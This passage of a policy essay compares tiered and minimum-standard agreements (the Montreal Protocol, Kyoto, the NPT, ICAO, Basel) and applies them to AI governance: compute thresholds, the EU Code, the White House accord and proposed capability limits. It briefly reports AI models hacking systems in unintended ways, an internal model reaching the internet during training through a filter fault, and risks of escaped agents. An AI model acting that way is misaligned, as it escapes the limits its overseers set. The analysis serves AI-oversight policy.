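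Without payments, differences between parties may not help at all, and in some models the stable groups stay very small. *Side payments*, a simulation of climate clubs, found that one or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of world emissions if the global benefits of cutting emissions were about three times the costs. The payments would total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

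### The Montreal Protocol

Governments used delayed duties, payments and penalties together to protect the ozone layer. In 1985 they signed a convention on research and monitoring that did not oblige anyone to cut the chemicals that damage it. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited some CFCs, used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries received a grace period in which they could even increase their use of these chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). To qualify, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person each year, and consumption is harder to fake than a claim of hardship.

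Later amendments turned the limits into complete bans. The halon dates below come from the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*.

| | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Halon freeze | 1992 | 2002 |
| Halon phase-out | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFC phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

The delay alone did not satisfy China and India, which stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. The fund pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. By 2014 it had provided more than $3 billion, according to the UN Environment Programme.

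Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) also discourages countries from staying out. It restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, although those that show they meet its limits can get an exemption. Each new member shrank the market open to those still outside, which could persuade reluctant countries to join.

The grace period worked partly because the first tier's duties made the second tier's cheaper to meet. Firms in industrialised countries had to find substitutes first, and others could then buy or copy them. In the example of A and B, B gains 2 from its lighter duty, so it would willingly take on the full duty only if the cost of that duty fell from 12 to below 8.

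All 198 parties to the original convention have also joined the protocol. By 2022 they had eliminated nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls, and the treaty's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Lower-tier countries did become a source of illegal CFCs. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States from countries where factories could still make them legally. Some producers also ignored the 2010 deadline. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one CFC had risen, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect this cheating by measuring the air, which they can't do for most dangerous AI work.

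Ozone was also an easier problem than most. Few companies made the chemicals, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. The treaty's success therefore does not prove that the same tiers would work where leading countries gain less.

### Kyoto's fixed division

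Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that climate change resembles ozone depletion in that the gases responsible stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and no nation can solve either problem alone. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also had two tiers. Industrialised countries were to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and developing countries had no limits.

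The Kyoto Protocol set no date for countries in its lower tier to move up. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar stayed there despite their wealth, as did China even after becoming the world's largest emitter. Before the final negotiations, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without new limits for developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada later withdrew. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

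Barrett thought enforcement was the deeper problem. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argued that Kyoto's limits were too generous, but that tightening them would achieve little unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. A country that missed its Kyoto target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this by rejecting a target for that period or leaving the treaty. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), he credited the Montreal Protocol's success partly to credible sanctions, but doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate for climate policy. He preferred separate but linked agreements for individual gases to a single treaty covering them all.

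Both explanations have merit. A timetable for moving up a tier would have addressed part of the Senate's complaint, but a country could have ignored the timetable as easily as the targets.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's permanent privilege

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two tiers according to whether they tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Those that did are the nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

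No other member can join the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty sets no date by which those five must disarm. India never joined the treaty, and its officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Israel and Pakistan also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

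Yet the bargain has lasted for more than half a century. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Most countries have reason to accept the lower tier as long as their neighbours do, and some also have an American promise of protection. Resentment has not ended the treaty, but it has made members less willing to strengthen it. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences both ended without an agreed document.

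An AI treaty could create a similar privilege. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training above a set level of compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Such a ban would favour companies that had already trained models above the limit if it let them keep using those models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on accepting oversight. This would give developers something in return, as civilian technology does under the nuclear treaty.

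### Compute and revenue thresholds in AI law

Existing AI laws have tiers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a compromise between what should be scrutinized and what regulators can measure. Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute and revenue.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models | Documentation and a copyright policy |
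| | Presumption of serious risk above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A public report before each new model's release |
| | The same developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Also a published safety framework, which they must follow |

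Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

New York changed its test for a large developer from compute spending, which indicates a model's likely capability, to revenue, which indicates a company's ability to pay. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law covered developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law uses California's revenue test. A start-up that spent $300 million on training and had no sales would therefore no longer count as a large developer, though its model could be just as dangerous as one from a company that does. The amendments also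 cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### Whether compute still tracks danger

Compute has become a poor guide to what a particular model can do. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, which calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Capability score | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US states)? |
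|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

The EU's compute threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that scored 22 points higher with little more than a quarter of the compute. California's threshold covers Grok 4 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored higher.

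Developers can make models more capable without using much more training compute. They can use better algorithms, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model compute for longer on each task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that further training for a special purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold laws it compared imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after training.

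The EU threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models and misses capable models trained with less compute. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). A higher threshold would cover fewer of the ordinary models but miss more of the capable ones.

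Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes. In April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that measures of capability should supplement the threshold and that the EU's AI Office can already designate models on that basis. The office could use this power on a model like Kimi K2.5, but it would first have to notice the model.

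Researchers disagree about how much rules should rely on training compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some favour compute thresholds, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk and others would combine them with more direct measures of it. The evidence best supports combining them. Regulators know a model's training compute before anyone can test it, and very large training runs still show which companies can advance the frontier. Compute can therefore help decide which models to test first, but a low figure doesn't show that a model is safe.

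A capability threshold can also rise without anyone revising it, if it is set relative to the best models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in Epoch AI's index. This definition would therefore include them, however much compute they used. But a relative definition would stop covering a model once the best models were far enough ahead, even if the model was as dangerous as before.

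### Gaming the threshold and leaks from the lower tier

A sharp threshold gives developers an incentive to stop just below it. Suppose crossing 10²⁵ operations brings duties that cost 10, and each additional 10²⁴ operations is worth 1 to a developer. A developer that wants to use 1.8 × 10²⁵ would gain only 8 from crossing, so it stays below. If duties costing 5 began at 10²⁵ and another 5 at 2 × 10²⁵, it would cross the first threshold, because the gain of 8 would exceed the cost of 5. Smaller steps weaken the incentive to stop just below a threshold, but they also give regulators more thresholds to enforce.

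Models below the threshold can also cause the harm that the upper tier is meant to prevent. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computer clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training, which spreads the work over many small clusters, could undermine the first condition, and cheaper training could undermine the second.

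A lower tier may not stay harmless for long, as open-weight models show. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts the gap at 6 to 7 months for a later model, GLM-5.3. Once an open-weight model is released, users can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

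A tier that exempted open models would therefore delay some misuse by months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary testing framework did not yet cover open models. Defenders can use the months of delay to fix the flaws that the strongest closed models find. Delay helps less against dangers they cannot patch, such as instructions for a biological weapon.

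### Signing some of the chapters

The EU's Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters. Several of the largest developers did not sign all three, and their choices on the White House accord do not match their choices on the Code.

| Company | Transparency and copyright chapters | Safety and security chapter | White House accord |
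|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

If companies had been required to sign the whole Code or none of it, xAI might have signed nothing, and the EU would have lost the company's promise on safety. xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter did little damage to other companies, since its copyright policy does not make an OpenAI model more dangerous. A company that rejects the safety chapter, however, may expose everyone to the risks it fails to address. Separate chapters therefore work best for subjects like copyright, where one company's choice has little effect on the others. They also let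 a company choose the promises that burden it least.

Meta may accept other safety commitments even though it refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Verdict's *Meta declines to sign EU AI code of practice* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*, citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Mark Zuckerberg helped draft the one-page American accord, which sets no penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed with the White House on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

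A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta and xAI therefore chose only how to prove that they comply.

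## Shared baselines

A shared baseline gives every party the same minimum duty, whereas a tiered rule gives different parties different duties. Each party can still demand more than the baseline. For example, if the EU and Australia agreed that every frontier model needs at least one outside test, the EU could still require three.

### Why a floor is easier to agree on

In the earlier example, three developers could not agree how long to test a model. A accepted only 6 to 12 months, B only 0 to 3 and C only 2 to 8, so no single length suited them all. If the rule set a minimum instead of a fixed length, B would still refuse anything above three months. But A and C could test their own models for longer than the minimum, so they would have much less reason to reject a low one. All three could then accept a minimum of up to three months.

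A might still have misgivings, because customers may treat any model that passes the three-month test as safe enough, and A would be paying for six months of testing that B skips. A floor is easier to agree on partly because the parties don't have to settle such disputes.

### What a floor protects against

How much a floor helps depends on how the parties' precautions combine. The table again uses the three parties with precautions at 9, 9 and 3, and adds a floor of 5. In the last column, the two careful parties treat the floor as a target and lower their precautions to 5.

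| Risk | No floor (9, 9, 3) | Floor of 5 (9, 9, 5) | Everyone drops to the floor (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Additive | 7 | 7.7 | 5 |
| Best-effort | 9 | 9 | 5 |

A floor helps most with weakest-link risks, such as the theft of model weights, because it raises the standards of the least careful party, on which everyone's protection depends. It does not help with best-effort risks. If the careful parties relax their own standards, everyone ends up less protected against additive and best-effort risks than before.

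A shared baseline covers only the dangers it lists and the parties that have joined it. Two developers that both meet a baseline for security can still race each other unless the baseline also covers speed.

### The least willing party

The main objection to floors is that they will be too low. In *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a book on the north-east Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the "law of the least ambitious programme". If a measure needs the consent of every significant party, and they judge it only on its own merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. In the example, the floor can be no higher than the three months B would accept, however dangerous A and C think the models are.

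Each of Underdal's two conditions suggests a way around the problem. A and C could drop the unanimity requirement and set a floor of up to eight months for themselves, though this would not protect them from B. Or they could link the floor to something else that B wants, such as access to their markets.

### When everyone complies

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states obey most treaties even without much enforcement. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes its members depart from what they would otherwise do. Members of deeper agreements have a stronger incentive to cheat, so those agreements need stronger penalties.

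Suppose three developers would test their models for 1, 4 and 6 months without an agreement, and each will cheat if a required minimum adds more than three months to its testing.

| Floor | Developers that comply | Total months of testing added | Shortest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 month |
| 4 months | 3 of 3 | 3 | 4 months |
| 7 months | 2 of 3 | 4 | 1 month |

Every developer complies with the first two floors, but the first changes nothing. The third adds the most testing even though one developer cheats, but it would be the wrong choice for a weakest-link risk because the shortest test is no longer than it was without a floor. For such risks, a low floor that everyone meets can do more good than a high one that the most careless party ignores.

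Defenders of shared minimum standards reply that a low standard can be raised later, and that even a low one gives the parties a common way to measure their conduct. Aviation and banking have had international minimum standards long enough to test both claims.

### Aviation standards and their audits

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. A country that cannot meet a standard must report the difference, and any country may require more. The convention also requires members to recognise each other's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness if the rules they were issued under are at least as strict as the minimum standards.

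For decades nobody systematically checked whether countries met ICAO's standards. In 1992 the American regulator, the FAA, began assessing the countries whose airlines flew to the United States, and in 1999 ICAO introduced mandatory audits. ICAO's auditors examine how a government oversees aviation, including its laws, inspectors and licensing. In the early 2020s the average country had implemented just under 70% of the items auditors check. Nearly every country had joined ICAO, but this common checklist revealed that many fell well short of its minimum standards.

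The audits matter most when other countries act on them. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand's oversight. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and that December the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped its airlines from opening routes to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, and the FAA restored the top rating in 2025.

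Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the audits began, but it is hard to say how much the audits contributed, because aircraft and many other things have also improved. The audits also miss some failures of oversight. The United States scored far above the average, but its regulator still misjudged the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Basel capital rules

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators from 12 countries, agreed that internationally active banks should have capital, which absorbs losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage counted for half and a loan to a rich country's government didn't count at all. A bank with $100 in company loans needed $8 of capital, and one with $100 in mortgages needed $4.

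Underdal's rule would have predicted a lower floor, because Japanese banks held relatively little capital and benefited from holding so little. But in 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that Japan then agreed to a common floor because its banks risked losing access to New York and London. Japan still won a concession that let its banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital.

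According to the Basel Committee's figures, the average capital ratio at large banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The rise suggests that the 8% floor had some effect, but the average was already above it before the rule existed. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's test, the agreement was deep for some banks but shallow for most.

The capital floor later weakened, although it stayed at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. In June 2007 Britain's regulator allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to do so, which reduced its required capital so much that it planned to raise its dividend. That September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing, and the capital rule did not measure that risk.

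In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise in which 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. Their models differed so much that a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10% could have reported between about 8% and 12%. Some banks might therefore have met the minimum only because of how they measured risk.

After the financial crisis, regulators raised the floor for the best-quality capital from an effective 2% to 7%, including a buffer, and added rules on short-term funding. They also barred banks from using their own models to bring risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Basel therefore supports the claim that floors can rise, but it took a crisis to bring about the largest increase, and raising the floor after an irreversible AI disaster would be too late.

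Enforcement against the most powerful members has remained weak. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers gave the EU's capital rules the second-lowest of four grades, and no penalty followed. In January 2025 Britain postponed the last set of rules until 2027, partly because it was unclear what the United States would do. Even when parties share a minimum standard and measure it the same way, their compliance can come to depend on whether their rivals comply.

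### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI and would certify the jurisdictions that met them. It would not inspect individual companies or models. Members would write two penalties into their own laws:

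- a ban on importing goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and
- possibly a ban on exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to them.

This penalises countries without a certificate, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions penalised countries that stayed out. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on who joins. Suppose certification would cost country X 5 units, and its AI-related trade is worth 4 units with the United States, 3 with the EU and 3 with everyone else.

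| Who refuses uncertified trade | X's loss without a certificate | Does X seek one? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU alone | 3 | No |
| The EU and the United States | 7 | Yes |
| The EU and the United States, but X replaces half the lost trade elsewhere | 3.5 | No |

A large market can therefore trigger wide adoption, while a large outsider willing to trade can undo it. As in Thailand's case, the organisation only has to publish its findings, because countries that already control their own borders apply the pressure.

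Members must also be willing to apply the penalty. The EU can believably threaten to refuse X's products if doing so costs it 1 and improves its safety by 2, but not American products if refusing them would cost it 20 and improve its safety by 10. The scheme would work best on small countries, but the most capable models come from the United States and China. The chip ban has the same limit, because the countries that design and make the best chips would have to impose it on themselves.

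The use of AI in a product would also be hard to detect. Inspectors can examine an aircraft on the runway, but a company that used an uncertified model to design a car part would leave little trace of it. A trade ban would not stop an escaped agent or stolen weights, so it would have to change the careless government's behaviour before any harm occurred. It would therefore depend heavily on the audits. If the auditors examined only laws and staffing, as ICAO's mostly do, a country could pass while a laboratory on its territory lost control of a model.

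No country appears to have adopted the proposal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a national minimum standard that Australia is planning. In November the Australian government announced that any frontier AI company that wants to operate there would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. The rule would apply to companies rather than their home countries, so Australia wouldn't need to judge another government's oversight. The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or the thresholds for which companies the rule would cover.

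### The White House accord

American companies and politicians have proposed several minimum safety standards. Six companies have signed one of them, the White House accord of September 29. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The accord's text is 308 words long. The companies first promise to monitor models during training and deployment for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces this wording. The companies commit to the accord's controls and audits whether or not any law requires them.

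The accord commits companies to having controls, but it sets no standard for how well those controls must work and names no common auditor or testing method. One company could monitor every action its agents take and another could monitor only a small sample, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

The accord also sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

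The critical blog post *Incumbent Advantage* makes essentially the same objection as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. It argues that every signatory already operated all four layers of control in the accord, and that the companies had publicly demanded stricter rules earlier that month. If so, perfect compliance would be little evidence that the accord had made anyone safer.

That criticism is mostly right about the written terms, but it probably goes too far. In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors, which would be odd if they all already had suitable ones. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed hacking incidents, so their existing controls had failed to do what the accord requires. Keeping that promise would be a real change, if anyone outside the companies could check it.

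The accord's origin also fits Underdal's rule. The White House had drafted an order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of a report in The Information. Both men signed the voluntary accord, which requires much less. However, the account relies on unnamed sources, and Trump's dislike of regulation might have produced the same result.

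### A standards body for three companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to set a shared minimum standard without waiting for the most reluctant companies. OpenAI said on September 15 that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they modelled their own body on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

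The planned body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require. It could supply much of what the accord lacks. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself or how it would share that work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

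Comparing the AI companies' planned group to FINRA makes it look stronger than it would be. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A company that disliked a new standard might leave the group.

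Starting with three willing companies gets around Underdal's first condition but leaves out some of the parties that a floor most needs to cover. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of assessments, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry also fear that the founders will write standards that keep competitors out.

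The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

Competition law may be one obstacle. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption that would let laboratories coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that six days after the heads of four laboratories endorsed a slowdown in September, four paying customers sued the companies for agreeing to restrict product improvements.

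Suspicion of an agreement to hold back a product is reasonable, because the agreement can raise profits as well as safety. A rule setting a minimum for security is easier to defend than one limiting how capable a model may be. If the government wrote either rule, rivals would not have to agree on it among themselves.

### From voluntary promises to law

Amodei's September essay described three kinds of coordination. Individual laboratories would first give outside evaluators permanent access, which is the only step that can start without anyone else's agreement. Frontier laboratories would then agree on common safety standards, and finally democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other. Each step would cover more of the sources of danger than the last, but would also involve more parties, with less reason to trust one another.

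Amodei's November essay moved from voluntary standards to American law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before each new round of training, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. thezvi notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum for legislation and opposes broad pre-emption of state laws.

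Three bills in Congress would set minimum standards of this kind, though the standards differ a good deal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
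| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards before internal use or release |

Congress could set a legal floor without Meta's consent, so Underdal's rule would apply to the members whose votes the bill needed rather than to the companies. But the law would not bind a laboratory in China, so the US government would still have to rely on negotiation there.

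### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would need adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety improved. The limits would also act as a floor by setting the minimum safeguards for each level of capability.

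OpenAI had a recent reason to want a common safety standard. On September 20, an internal model connected to the internet during training because of a fault in the network filters. Infobae reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that the pause had weakened the company's competitive position somewhat, and argued that a common standard would let developers be careful without falling behind.

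Their argument matches the race model, in which a firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. But their proposal contains no number, deadline, arbiter or role for the government, so developers could all endorse it today without learning whether they disagree.

Altman and Brockman had made a similar proposal in May 2023, when they suggested an annual limit on the growth of the most powerful AI. Three and a half years later, they were still proposing that developers agree on a limit. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that many people now favour pacing but nobody knows what it means or how to put it into effect, which is one explanation for the slow progress.

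### Agreeing on a floor but not on the ruler

The exchange over perplexity, described earlier as a dispute between competing rules, also shows how hard it is to measure a minimum standard that both sides want. In OpenAI's post, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers stay below a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He gave the example of finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Kaplan agreed that the industry must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

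Pachocki argues for using perplexity because new abilities have appeared as it fell. He reports it as loss, its logarithm. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit just above that range would therefore take effect before anyone had seen the danger, unlike a limit based on known dangerous abilities.

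Loss has the same weakness as a measure for Anthropic's models as for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家. A limit of 135 on the index would have stopped the third model and allowed the first two, but no limit on loss could reliably have separated them.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, and that many took far fewer. A shared baseline that applied only to models above that threshold would miss most of the year's releases from one of the leading developers.

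Even if everyone accepted loss as the measure, developers would need to measure it on the same text. Pachocki's figures show how well OpenAI's models predict the company's internal code. Anthropic cannot test its models on that code unless OpenAI shares it. But a developer that had the text could train on it and improve its score without making its model much more capable. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and test every model on it. It would have to choose the kind of text carefully. Pachocki warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

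Regulators could borrow the method of the Basel exercise with 32 banks by giving several laboratories the same open-weight model and asking each to report the model's loss and capability score. If the results varied widely, regulators would know before relying on a common limit that it would mean something different in each laboratory.

The spacing of successive limits would also be a problem. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so loss can fall only so far, and nobody knows where it will stop. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that point. A series of limits spaced 0.05 apart might therefore begin with manageable steps and end with one that was far too large.

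Others would limit the resources used to develop AI rather than the capabilities of the resulting models. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the computing power that companies use to improve AI's capabilities. They favor a broad definition of capabilities research, even if it covers some harmless work, because companies would have a reason to relabel their research to escape the limit. Restricting computing power avoids the need to measure a model's intelligence, but inspectors would have to see what each company's computers were doing. The same amount of computing power would also allow faster progress as algorithms improved.

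Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the companies would not have to settle the argument themselves. CAISI could limit either the growth of capabilities or the inputs to developing frontier models, and could require specified levels of human oversight. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the pretraining advances that Pachocki thinks are possible in 2027 might arrive before then.
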